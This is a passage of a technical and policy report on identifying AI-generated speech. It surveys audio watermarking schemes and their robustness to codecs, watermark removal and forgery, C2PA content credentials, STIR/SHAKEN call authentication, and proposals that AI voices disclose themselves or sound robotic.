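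and penalises the embedder most where the mark is loudest relative to the speech. The team trained the networks on 4,500 hours of recordings. Listeners then gave marked clips an average quality score of 77 out of 100, against 80 for the untouched originals.

A watermark avoids one weakness of ordinary detectors, which can mistake real speech for fake after a vocoder or neural codec has rebuilt it. San Roman's team compared AudioSeal with a classifier trained to recognise Voicebox, a speech generator from Meta. The classifier perfectly separated Voicebox clips from untouched recordings, but its accuracy fell to between 70% and 91% when the recordings had also been through a vocoder. AudioSeal scored 100% in both tests because only the Voicebox clips carried its mark.

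AudioSeal's detector can also find a marked passage inside a longer recording. When one second of a ten-second clip carried the mark, the region it flagged overlapped the true one with a score of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. WavMark, another watermarking system, works in one-second blocks and scored 0.35. AudioSeal's precision would help an investigator who suspects someone has replaced a few words in a genuine interview.

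### Presence, payload and timing

Some watermarks, called zero-bit marks, can only be detected as present or absent. Others carry a payload, a short binary message such as a code for the provider, model version or customer. AudioSeal can do both, because its detector has one output for presence and 16 more for the bits of a message, which allow 65,536 different codes.

A watermark can be added to finished audio or while the audio is being generated. AudioSeal marks finished audio from any source, which *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) calls a post-hoc method. In-generation methods build the mark into the process that creates the sound. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) places it in the audio tokens of speech models such as Moshi and CosyVoice3. A decoder turns these tokens, which are codes for short slices of sound, into a waveform. *MelShield* (2026)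 describes an in-generation mark with a payload for telling apart many users of a speech generator.

According to *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026), in-generation methods cannot mark existing audio and require the developer to retrain or fine-tune the generator. Post-hoc methods avoid both limits, but they add the mark in a separate step, which anyone running an open generator on their own computer can skip. A mark trained into the generator's parameters should be harder to avoid, although further training might weaken it.

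### Why naming a system is harder than flagging AI

A watermark detector can pool evidence from a whole clip to decide whether it is AI-generated, but it has to recover a code to name the system that produced the clip. If distortion gives each bit of a 16-bit code a 5% chance of being misread, independently of the others, the chance of reading all 16 bits correctly is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%.

False matches make identification harder still. If 1,000 systems have registered codes, a random reading matches one of them with probability 1,000/65,536, or about 1.5%. Accepting codes with one wrong bit would raise the detector's success rate from 44% to 81%, but each registered code would then match 17 possible readings instead of one. With codes assigned at random, a random reading would match at least one system about 23% of the time.

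Error correction offers a better trade-off. The embedder sends extra bits so the detector can correct some misreadings. In the simplest version, it sends each bit three times and the detector takes a majority vote. The detector then gets a bit wrong only if it misreads at least two of the three copies, which has a probability of 3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³, or about 0.7%. All 16 bits are right 89% of the time, and the false-match rate stays at 1.5%.

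Repeating a 16-bit message three times means fitting 48 bits into the space of 16, which may make each bit fainter and easier to misread. Chernin and Fetaya's system, CRAW, sends a 10-bit message as 30 bits in this way. They also tried two more complex codes, Reed–Solomon and LDPC, but simple repetition worked best because neural codecs scatter errors evenly across the message instead of damaging a run of neighbouring bits. A 10-bit message has only 1,024 possible values, which is plenty for naming a few dozen companies. But if 1,000 systems had codes, about 98% of random readings would match one of them.

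Repetition also cannot recover a message that distortion has wiped out. If the detector reads each bit correctly only 52% of the time, taking the majority of three readings raises that to just 53%.

AudioSeal limits false matches by checking for the presence signal before it reads the payload. San Roman's team set that check to pass only one unmarked clip in 1,000, then tested attribution on 100,000 marked five-second clips and averaged the results over a range of edits. With 10,000 registered versions, AudioSeal named the right one for 56.4% of clips, and its false attribution rate was 11.84%. It did not flag most of the remaining clips as marked.

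In practice, bit errors are not independent. Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, found that after strong reverberation AudioSeal still read 87% of bits correctly but recovered only 22% of messages intact. If the errors had been independent, about 11% of messages would have survived, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the clips.

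### Ordinary edits and neural codecs

In 2025, researchers reproduced nine published watermarking schemes and tested them against 22 kinds of distortion. These were signal-level, such as noise and filtering; physical-level, such as playing a clip aloud and re-recording it; or AI-induced, such as neural codecs. Watermarks best survive signal-level distortions, which developers can easily simulate during training.

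Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of how well audio watermarks survive distortion, *AudioMarkBench*. They marked 40,000 clips with each of three schemes, AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre. The clips were up to five seconds long, and half came from a collection balanced across 25 languages. The team set each detector to miss fewer than 1% of the marks on undistorted clips and to flag fewer than 1% of unmarked clips.

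Echo, filtering and changes of speed had little effect on the watermarks, which had been trained to withstand these distortions. Opus, a codec used in many internet calls, often removed the marks while leaving the audio in good condition, as did the neural codecs EnCodec and SoundStream. Noise erased marks from women's voices more often than from men's, so a scheme's average performance may overstate how well it protects some speakers.

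RAW-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Özer and colleagues, added a fourth scheme, SilentCipher, and applied 20 distortions to speech, music and environmental sounds. Five expert listeners helped set two strengths for each distortion, one barely noticeable and one audible but acceptable. The table gives the percentage of messages that each detector decoded with no wrong bits at the stronger setting.

| Distortion | AudioSeal | SilentCipher | Timbre | WavMark |
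|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Background noise | 95% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Reverberation | 22% | 45% | 57% | 73% |
| Change of speed | 72% | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| MP3 compression | 92% | 14% | 92% | 29% |
| EnCodec | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Descript Audio Codec (DAC) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reverberation matters for phone calls because using a speakerphone in a bare room adds some. But neural codecs damaged the watermarks most. AudioSeal resisted EnCodec, probably because its design borrows EnCodec's architecture, but it did not resist DAC.

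Özer's group then retrained AudioSeal and SilentCipher on the stronger distortions. SilentCipher's score on reverberation rose from 45% to 95%, partly because its watermark was louder. AudioSeal's score on EnCodec rose from 65% to 79%. Neither recovered any messages after DAC. The researchers think the problem is fundamental, because a watermark has to be hidden in the part of the sound that people cannot hear, and codecs discard that part. If both technologies keep improving, they expect codecs to end up removing the watermarks. A codec is also usually the last program to handle the audio before it reaches the listener.

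Published figures for the same scheme can differ greatly. San Roman's team reported that AudioSeal's detector was 98% accurate after EnCodec compression, whereas Chernin and Fetaya gave it a score of 0.15 out of 1. Part of the gap comes from the codec's settings, since more of the watermark is likely to survive when the codec keeps more data. Özer's group kept at least twice as much data per second as Chernin and Fetaya did. The choice of detection threshold also matters. San Roman's team picked the best threshold for each distortion after the fact, while Chernin and Fetaya fixed theirs in advance on clean audio.

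### Marks designed to survive neural codecs

Two newer systems put the watermark where a neural codec will preserve it. Chen, Lai and colleagues, in *Latent-Mark*, start from the observation that a codec describes each moment of sound with a vector and rebuilds the audio from those vectors. Their program adjusts the waveform slightly, in 150 small steps, until the vectors lean in a secret direction v. The detector runs the suspect clip through the codec's encoder and calculates the average lean,

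score = (1/L) Σ ⟨z_t, v⟩,

where z_t is the vector at moment t and L is the number of moments. It flags the clip if the score exceeds a threshold that the researchers calculate from unmarked audio. The mark is zero-bit, so it cannot name anyone.

On two speech collections, 81% and 93% of these marks survived SNAC, a neural codec, compared with 5% and 8% of AudioSeal's. Across eight collections, which also covered music and background sounds, survival ranged from 58% to 93%. The researchers had also used SNAC to design the marks. With three other codecs, more than 94% of the marks survived, but this test used only marks that had already survived SNAC. Versions tuned to a mixture of unrelated codecs did worse, with survival often between 50% and 70%. The detector also wrongly flagged up to 9% of unmarked clips, depending on the collection, which would be far too many for a platform that checks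 millions of recordings.

*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) applies a similar idea to a watermark that carries a payload. The method adds the watermark to EnCodec's internal representation of the sound. The watermark was robust to EnCodec even without training against that codec. Much of the loss in sound quality came from EnCodec itself.

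CRAW takes the more familiar approach of training against harder distortions. Chernin and Fetaya added a neural codec, FACodec, to the distortions used to train the Timbre scheme. On TiCodec, which was not used in training, the F1 score for detecting the watermark rose from 0.03 to 0.90. But the watermark became much more audible, with estimated speech quality falling from 4.0, roughly the level at which listeners cannot hear a difference, to 3.1.

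The rest of the design restores that quality. The detector learns which moments of a clip to rely on, so the mark no longer has to be equally strong throughout. A further step removes the mark from the tenth of the spectrogram where it would harm the sound most. That cut the TiCodec score to 0.68, but error correction brought it back up to 0.84.

The table compares CRAW with three of the five schemes that Chernin and Fetaya tested on 2,620 clips. They set each detector to flag 1% of unmarked clips.

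| Distortion | AudioSeal | Timbre | AWARE | CRAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 at a very low bitrate | 0.858 | 0.885 | 0.458 | 0.994 |
| EnCodec | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.252 | 0.987 |
| TiCodec | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0.826 |
| Heavy noise, then a denoiser | 0.034 | 0.117 | 0.629 | 0.944 |
| Rebuilding with the HiFi-GAN vocoder | 0.014 | 0.809 | 0.713 | 0.995 |

The denoiser row suggests that watermarks may not survive everyday calls, because calling apps routinely clean up speech before they send it. CRAW holds up well against denoising, and its result on EnCodec counters much of the 2025 pessimism. However, the F1 score only measures whether enough bits of a known message came through, which is easier than picking the right company from a long list. The tests also apply one distortion at a time, apart from the noise added before denoising, whereas a real phone call combines several.

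CRAW would also be awkward for live conversation. It takes 171 milliseconds of computing per clip, compared with 21 without the step that protects sound quality. Chernin and Fetaya consider the longer time acceptable for recordings but leave real-time use for future work.

### SynthID spreads beyond Google

These benchmarks do not include SynthID, the watermark that companies have meanwhile settled on. SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for AI-generated images, video, audio and text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). Other large providers of synthetic speech adopted it in 2026. Sood (2026), in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*, reported on ElevenLabs' decision in June. The company's *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* explains that the rollout began with all text-to-speech from free users and a few paid features, and that ElevenLabs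 planned to extend it to every subscription tier and audio product during July. Audio that ElevenLabs generated before June 2026 has no SynthID watermark.

OpenAI used its own audio watermark in an earlier product, Voice Engine. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that supported audio from ChatGPT and its developer service has included SynthID since 31 July. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also lists NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow soon.

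Three public detectors look for these marks in audio files, and they do not cover the same companies.

| Detector | Marks it can find | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao | AI from Google or one of its partners made or edited the file |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI only | The file was generated by, or exported from, OpenAI's tools |
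| ElevenLabs' Audio Detector | ElevenLabs only | ElevenLabs generated the file, according to a watermark or a classifier |

Google's detector had been open only to selected testers for more than a year. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that Google opened it to everyone on 7 October. The detector comes closest to answering whether AI made a clip at all, but its list does not include ElevenLabs. According to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, no other platform can currently read its marks. Someone with a suspicious voicemail therefore has to try at least two websites, even though both companies use SynthID.

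If ElevenLabs' tool finds no watermark, it falls back on an older classifier that judges the sound statistically. A positive result can come from either method, so it does not prove that the file contains a watermark. The company says that, on unmodified files, 99% of the clips the classifier flags are from ElevenLabs (precision) and that it catches 80% of ElevenLabs clips (recall).

As with source tracing, none of these results identifies the agent or the principal. OpenAI points out that its tool does not show who created a file or why.

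### Watermarks in live conversation

Some live speech already carries a watermark. OpenAI says that supported audio from GPT-Live has included SynthID since 31 July, both in ChatGPT Voice and in products that other developers build on GPT-Live. ElevenLabs says that watermarking adds no delay in nearly all cases, so speed should not prevent it from marking voice agents. But ElevenLabs customers can also choose models from other companies, and speech from those models generally has no watermark.

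A caller still cannot check a mark during an ordinary conversation, because the public detectors need a file. They would have to record the call, upload the recording and wait for a result. A bank or phone company could automate the check, since OpenAI lets developers use its detector in their own software, but that would help only if the mark survived the phone line. Fletcher says that ElevenLabs' marks survive trimming, faster playback, compression and file conversion, but does not mention telephone transmission. OpenAI warns that its tool may miss a mark if a clip is very short or if compression or noise has degraded it.

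The evidence for SynthID's robustness on audio comes from the companies that use it. Fletcher reports a high detection rate and a low false positive rate in ElevenLabs' own tests, but gives no numbers. Google's technical paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports detection rates of about 99% under severe edits, but it covers images, which don't have to pass through a speech codec. Independent researchers do not seem to have published a test of SynthID on speech. Such a test is now easier to run, because anyone can distort a marked clip and check whether Google's public detector still finds the watermark.

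### Removal and forgery

A watermark can be removed, so that a marked clip looks unmarked, or forged, so that a clip carries the mark of a system that did not produce it. Compression often removes marks by accident, but accidental forgery is rare. In tests by Liu's group, ordinary edits almost never made an unmarked clip look marked. The exception was very coarse rounding of the audio samples, which also damaged the sound quality.

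A deliberate attacker's success depends on what they know about the detector. Liu's group found that attackers who queried a detector many times could remove marks while keeping the audio quality good, but the marks held up well against attackers who made few queries. Forging marks through queries badly damaged the audio. Attackers who had the detector's internal parameters could both remove and forge marks under all three schemes without much loss of quality.

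San Roman's team also found that the watermark was far easier to remove with access to the detector's internals. They recommend publishing the training code but keeping the detector's parameters secret. Contrary to that advice, anyone can download AudioSeal's trained detector, so a company that wanted to rely on AudioSeal would do better to train a private copy. Public detectors for SynthID keep their parameters on the companies' servers, but users can still query them, so limiting each user's queries is part of the protection.

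Forged watermarks are a bigger problem than removed ones when someone wants to attribute a clip to a particular system. Suppose an investigator finds a company's mark in 98% of its system's clips and in 0.1% of other clips. Finding the mark then multiplies the odds that the system made a clip by 980. If removal becomes so common that only 49% of the company's clips still carry a readable mark, the factor falls to 490, still very strong evidence. If forgers instead put the mark on 5% of other clips, the factor drops to about 20. This pattern is general, because removal mostly reduces the number of marks the investigator finds, while forgery makes each mark weaker evidence.

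Removal and forgery also harm different people. Removing a watermark helps a fraudster pass off a clone as real. Forging one could get an innocent provider blamed for a scam, or let the subject of an embarrassing but genuine recording dismiss it as AI-generated. If the payload identifies a customer, a forged mark implicates that customer, so the provider would need to check the clip against its own account records before acting on the mark.

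Fletcher says that ElevenLabs' marks cannot be copied onto audio the company did not generate, and that each file has its own pattern. A pattern that depends on the particular sound would make copying harder, because it would not fit another recording. But Fletcher gives no details of any test, and Liu's group did not try copying a mark from one clip to another. A real mark can also be on real speech. Google's detector covers files that AI has "created or edited", so a genuine interview that someone has cleaned up with a product that adds the mark might test positive.

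### What a missing mark proves

Finding no watermark proves very little. OpenAI's tool gives an inconclusive result when it finds none, because the file may be older than the watermark, it may come from an unsupported product, or editing may have removed the watermark. The speech could also come from a generator that adds no watermark.

A missing watermark is evidence that a clip is real, but how strong that evidence is depends on how much synthetic speech carries a mark that a detector can still read. If the share is 30%, finding no mark multiplies the odds that a clip is synthetic by about 0.7, so a listener who thought the chances were even should lower that estimate only to 41%. To cut the odds to a tenth of their starting value, companies would have to mark 90% of all synthetic speech with a signal that survives. The share is lower among the clips that matter most, because fraudsters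 can choose a generator that adds no mark.

A missing watermark can also mislead automated detectors. Resemble AI's *The watermark shortcut* summarises a 2026 paper by Müller and Debus, who found that detectors of synthetic speech can learn to rely on watermarks. If the fakes in the training data are watermarked and the real recordings are not, a detector may treat an unmarked fake as real. The remedy is to watermark both kinds of recording consistently during training. The paper's detailed results come from one detector design and one dataset, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

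A missing watermark is strong evidence that a voice did not come from a particular system only if that system's speech should carry one. Suppose every genuine call from a bank's assistant carries a particular provider's mark, 95% of those marks remain readable after the phone call, and fraudsters use unmarked generators. A fraudulent call is then 20 times more likely than a genuine one to have no readable mark. The bank could check for the mark in recordings of suspicious calls that customers send in. To check during the call, a customer would need to know which mark to expect and have a detector that works on live sound.

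## Signed provenance for recordings and phone calls

With signed provenance, a company that generates speech can attach a record of where the speech came from, protected by a cryptographic signature. The signer uses a private key to create the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. Detectors and source tracers estimate the origin from the sound, so they make mistakes even when everyone is honest. A signature check avoids that kind of mistake, but the signed record itself may be false.

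Missing provenance records are a more common problem than false ones. Converting a clip to another format can destroy its record by accident, whereas a false record requires a dishonest signer, a stolen key or a flaw in the checking software.

### Content Credentials for an audio file

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with more than 500 members, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). The group calls its records Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) sets out the format in version 2.3 of its specification, and version 2.4 followed in April. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how to label AI output. Suppose a bank's voice company generates a recorded message:

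1. The company's software writes assertions, which are statements about the file. They give the time of creation and the name of the software, and they label the source as a trained model. An optional assertion can name the model and the degree of human oversight.
2. The software calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any of the bytes it covers change. The hash covers the audio but leaves out the space that holds the record itself. C2PA calls this a hard binding.
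3. The software lists the assertions, including the hash, in a claim and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.
4. The manifest goes into the file with a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that the signing key belongs to that product. A time-stamping service can add the date.
5. The recipient's checking program, called a validator, recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list.

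Editing software that supports the C2PA standard adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, and it can mark where a change occurred. One of C2PA's examples records that AI replaced a vocal phrase between seconds 68 and 72 of an audio file. Such a record would help someone investigating a doctored interview, but only if the forger used software that records the change and left the record in place.

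Since version 2.0, C2PA's trust list has been meant for certificates issued to hardware and software, and the format no longer identifies people. The signature on the bank's message would therefore normally come from the voice company's product. The bank could sign too, but validators would probably have to add the bank to their own trust lists.

ElevenLabs uses C2PA credentials alongside SynthID watermarks, according to Fletcher. OpenAI has added Content Credentials to images since 2024, but it has announced only SynthID for audio.

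### Weaknesses in the checks

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and several validators. They found that an attacker can replace a manifest's timestamp without detection, and that the specification does not require validators to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. In one case, a photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

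Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. Under C2PA's specification, validators should be able to check a properly timestamped manifest indefinitely. Golaszewski's examples are all images, but the faults lie in the handling of certificates and timestamps, so audio files should have them too. The team advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until the coalition fixes these problems.

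An attacker can also remove a manifest and attach a new one with different assertions, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes. A fraudster with access to a trusted signing key could strip the label "made by a trained model" from a clone and sign the clip again as an ordinary recording, with a valid signature. C2PA does not claim to prevent this. Under its principles, the specification should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad, only whether it is well formed, tied to the file and free from tampering.

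### Finding a lost manifest

A watermark can help recover a manifest that someone has removed from a recording, through a link that C2PA calls a soft binding. The voice company embeds an identifier in the sound as a watermark and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a website later strips the file's metadata, a checking program can read the identifier and retrieve the copy. Digimarc, a watermarking company, describes a web browser doing this automatically.

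The watermark's payload has to be long enough to identify one manifest among many. A company that generates a million clips would need at least 20 bits, plus any used for error correction, but AudioSeal's payload has only 16.

A soft binding can also use a fingerprint, which a program calculates from the sound and compares with a database. This requires no change to the audio, but different clips may have similar fingerprints. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites attacks in which specially made content matches a legitimate record and inherits its history. C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of the hash. A recovered manifest describes the file that the company signed, and someone may have edited the clip since.

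C2PA keeps a list of approved soft-binding methods. Fletcher wrote that ElevenLabs hoped SynthID would be added to it, so that credentials could be recovered for audio that had been stripped of them.

### Why a live call is harder to sign

A hash requires a finished file, and a call has none until it ends. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification avoids this problem for live video by having the broadcaster sign the stream in short segments. That works because the viewer's player receives the same bytes that the broadcaster signed. On a phone call, carriers may compress the speech again as it passes between networks, so the bytes that arrive differ from those that left. An ordinary phone line also cannot carry a manifest. So even if the speech in a voicemail came from a signed file, the recording is a new file made at the recipient's end and has no Content Credentials.

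Researchers have tried sending proof of provenance in the audio itself. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of phone-quality speech, or 25 bits per second. At that rate, assuming no errors, a compact 512-bit digital signature would take about 20 seconds to send, and a one-kilobyte certificate would take more than five minutes.

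CallShield sends neither. The bank and the customer agree on a secret key in advance, for example when the customer opens an account. During the call, their devices exchange four short messages in which the caller's device proves that it holds the key without revealing it. Only 67% of watermarked messages arrived without a single wrong bit on clean audio, so the system corrects errors and resends failed messages. With these measures, authentication succeeded 99.2% of the time on clean audio and more than 95% of the time under common distortions, and no attacker without the key got through. Authentication took 63 seconds on average, so a fraudster could make a frightening request before it finished.

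### How carriers sign calls

The system already in use signs the message that sets up the call and leaves the sound alone. It is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards behind it, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires American carriers to use it on networks that run on internet protocol (IP). The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) describes the process:

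1. The caller's carrier creates a small token containing the caller's number, the carrier's name and an attestation level (A, B or C).
2. The carrier signs the token with its private key and puts it into the set-up message, along with the address of the matching public key.
3. Other carriers pass the message on.
4. The recipient's carrier fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

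The level describes what the signing carrier knows.

| Level | Does the carrier know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | A bank calls from a line its carrier supplies |
| B (partial) | Yes | No | The bank calls through a second carrier that has not checked its right to the number |
| C (gateway) | No | No | A US carrier passes on a call from abroad |

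The B example could easily involve an honest voice agent. A bank may lawfully display its main number on calls it places through another company's lines, and if that company's carrier has not verified the arrangement, calls from the bank's real assistant get a lower level than they deserve. A fraudster who rents a number and gives the carrier enough identification can properly receive an A, because at that level the carrier vouches that the displayed number belongs to its customer, regardless of how the customer intends to use it.

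### Unsigned and wrongly signed calls

TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, collects figures from hundreds of carriers. In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls reaching those carriers were signed, the highest share TransNexus has recorded, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). Calls with an A attestation made up 33.8%, up from 30.1% in December 2025.

The share of call traffic that carriers sign depends heavily on which carriers are involved. In 2025, carriers signed 85% of the traffic between the largest US networks but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones, according to the telecoms company TNS, as reported in BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*.

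Older networks are a large part of the gap because the signature cannot cross a stretch of network that does not use IP, so a signed call can arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* raises the suspicion that some carriers deliberately route calls through such networks to hide that they signed them. In 2025 the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* proposed requiring carriers on older networks to adopt a different form of authentication. They would have two years to do so or finish moving to IP, according to *FCC Rulemaking Targets the Non-IP Caller ID Authentication Gap*.

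International calls remain a weak point because the certificates come from a US-centred system. A level C on a foreign call shows which American carrier let it in, which helps investigators trace the call but gives the recipient no information about the caller. Fraudsters can also hide a call's origin by using a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and places calls as if from ordinary mobile phones. TNS names SIM boxes as one reason a level A has become less trustworthy.

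Carriers also sign calls at higher levels than they should. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden robocalls. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies, and found that more than half had an A or a B. The A ratings were false, but the B ratings may have been accurate because a carrier that gives a B does not vouch for the number, so the combined figure doesn't show how many attestations were false.

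The data conflict on whether an A makes a call more trustworthy. In TransNexus's August data, robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls and 1.6% of those with an A, so a call with an A was about half as likely to be a robocall as the average call. However, Numeracle, a caller identity company, told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had an A, while in TransNexus's data two months later, only 30% of all calls did. If those two figures were comparable, an A would make a call slightly more suspicious. They probably aren't, because many robocalls are legal and the companies see different traffic, but neither company's figures would justify trusting a call because of its A.

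The scheme's governing body can withdraw a carrier's right to sign calls. According to the FCC, the only carriers that body has permanently removed on its own initiative had failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter vetting of carriers and tighter rules for giving a call an A-level attestation.

### Showing the caller's name

Rabhi's group notes that the attestation levels mean little to people answering the phone. Branded calling aims to fix this by displaying a verified business name, and TransNexus and other companies already sell such services. In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to send verified caller information whenever they pass an A attestation to the recipient's phone. A name would help recipients more than a letter would, but it would be only as reliable as the carrier's checks on the customer placing the call.

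The banner in Revolut's app does not depend on carriers, because the bank itself confirms whether it is on the line. A fraudster who obtained an undeserved A-level attestation still could not make the banner confirm the call.

### The bank call

The table shows which of the five questions each method would answer for the call that opens "Hello, this is your bank's AI assistant". Content Credentials apply only if the bank sends the greeting as an audio file.

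| Method | Status in late 2026 | Synthetic? | Voice it resembles | Generator | Agent | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | In use for files | Yes | Only if the manifest lists the voice sample | Yes | No | Only if the bank signs too |
| STIR/SHAKEN, level A | In use in the US | No | No | No | No | Partly: the number's subscriber |
| Branded calling | In use; FCC rule proposed | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the carrier checked the name |
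| Banner in the bank's app | In use at Revolut | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| CallShield | Research prototype | No | No | No | No | Yes, if only the bank holds the key |

The phone methods can distinguish between two calls that sound identical. If two banks rent the same voice and generator, their calls still come from different subscribers, and each bank's name appears on the screen for its own calls. The methods work equally well against a perfect clone, as long as the fraudster cannot obtain an undeserved attestation or a misleading business name.

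The number, name and banner would stay the same if the bank replaced its language model or had an employee read the model's answers aloud. A valid signature on the number identifies a subscriber to a phone service, whoever or whatever is speaking.

The subscriber is often not the principal. If a bank hires a contact centre that calls from its own lines, the carrier's customer is the contact centre. When Grok Bot phones a restaurant for a user, the number probably belongs to the company that runs the bot or to its phone supplier. Even if the call is validly signed, the restaurant may not know who wants the table unless the agent also presents a credential that names its principal.

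## Requiring AI voices to disclose that they are AI

Disclosure means telling listeners, in a form they can perceive, that a voice is artificial. They need no app, recording or trained ear, but they have to rely on the speaker's honesty. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China have therefore made some disclosures compulsory, though they disagree about what should have to be revealed.

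### What a speaker can disclose

A disclosure can contain any of three statements:

1. "This is an AI."
2. "This is system X."
3. "This acts for Y."

The disclosure "This is an AI" combines two of the five questions, whether the sound is synthetic and whether an AI agent chose the words. The answers are usually the same, but they differ for someone who types their own words into a speech aid with a synthetic voice, and for an employee who reads a model's responses aloud.

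An AI voice that says "This is system X" could be naming its voice generator, its language model or the product. If a bank's assistant gave the name of its language model, it might have to correct itself during the call if the platform switched to a backup model. A product name is more stable but tells the customer little about the technology the assistant uses.

The disclosure "This acts for Y" identifies whom the caller represents, which is what a bank's customer most needs to know but also what a fraudster is most likely to lie about. A caller's admission that it is an AI is easier to believe because the caller usually loses something by making it, as the sales experiments below show.

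### A statement, a tone or a robotic sound

A spoken statement can convey all three messages to anyone who understands the language. A tone, which is a type of earcon (a short sound with a fixed meaning), takes less time and works in any language, but only for people who have learned what it means. A robotic sound lasts as long as the voice does. In practice, neither a tone nor a robotic sound can convey more than "this is an AI". A company could give its system its own tone, but customers would have to remember it and a fraudster could play it too.

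The forms also differ in how likely the disclosure is to remain when someone shares only part of a recording. Suppose a voice agent repeats a two-second statement every minute and someone cuts a ten-second excerpt at random. The excerpt contains a whole statement only if it starts within the eight seconds before a statement begins, so the chance is 8/60, or about 13%.

| Form | What it can convey | Chance that a ten-second excerpt contains it |
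|---|---|---|
| Two-second statement at the start of a long call | All three messages | Close to zero |
| The same statement every minute | All three messages | 13% |
| Half-second tone every minute | "This is an AI" | 16% |
| Permanently robotic sound | "This is an AI" | 100% |

There is little evidence on how well people understand a tone. The nearest comparison is with visual labels. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes user tests of icons for AI content in several EU countries. Icons with a clear word such as "modified", which a tone cannot include, were significantly more noticeable and clearer than those without one.

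### The proposal that AI should sound robotic

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan favour the permanent sound. Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, argue as follows:

1. AI voices can now imitate human speech down to regional accents, and they will soon handle many customer service calls and make calls for individuals.
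2. Talking to a machine differs in kind from talking to a person. A person can be a friend, whereas an AI is at best a tool and at worst a means of manipulation, with an agenda set by whoever controls it. People therefore need to know which they are talking to.
3. Labels cannot do this job, because AI speech comes in too many forms. The signal has to work in any language and culture, and in a clip as short as one second, without limiting what the system can say.
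4. A ring modulator meets these requirements. It is cheap, works in real time, leaves speech intelligible and already sounds robotic to people because film and television used it for robots.
5. Most AI speech will come from the popular services of large companies, so a convention among those companies would cover most of it.

One proposal is that responsible companies should apply a ring modulator to their AI voices at a standard frequency between 30 and 80 hertz, with a strength of at least 20%.

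A ring modulator multiplies a sound by a steady wave. If the result is mixed with the original speech x(t), the output is

y(t) = x(t) · [1 + m·sin(2πft)],

where f is the wave's frequency and m its strength. With f = 30 hertz and m = 0.2, the speech swings between 80% and 120% of its normal amplitude thirty times a second, which listeners hear as a rough buzz. Each component of the voice also gains two faint companions. A component at 1,000 hertz, for example, gains one at 970 and one at 1,030, each a tenth as strong. The effect should therefore survive a phone line that carries no sound at 30 hertz.

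The second and fourth of the five premises are the easiest to dispute. Many callers have no interest in friendship with a call-centre worker, who also follows an employer's agenda, as one reader of the essay pointed out. But a listener who doesn't want friendship may still want to know whether the other party can exercise judgement or feel pity.

Readers who listened to the samples also questioned whether people would recognise the voices as robotic. Several thought they sounded like over-compressed audio or a failing internet call. This makes the effect particularly unsuitable for telephone calls, where listeners could mistake it for a poor line. A reader with slightly impaired hearing found the strongest sample, at 40%, almost too garbled to follow, and another warned that the effect makes speech nearly impossible to understand for some people with hearing problems. These are only a few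 blog comments, but they contradict the claim that the effect is harmless and instantly familiar.

Some readers preferred a flat, less expressive voice or an opening sentence such as "I'm a bot, not a person". Schneier and Raghavan expect companies to test different settings, which could make the effect less harsh. Listeners would also be more likely to miss a weaker effect.

### Fraudsters, silence and speech aids

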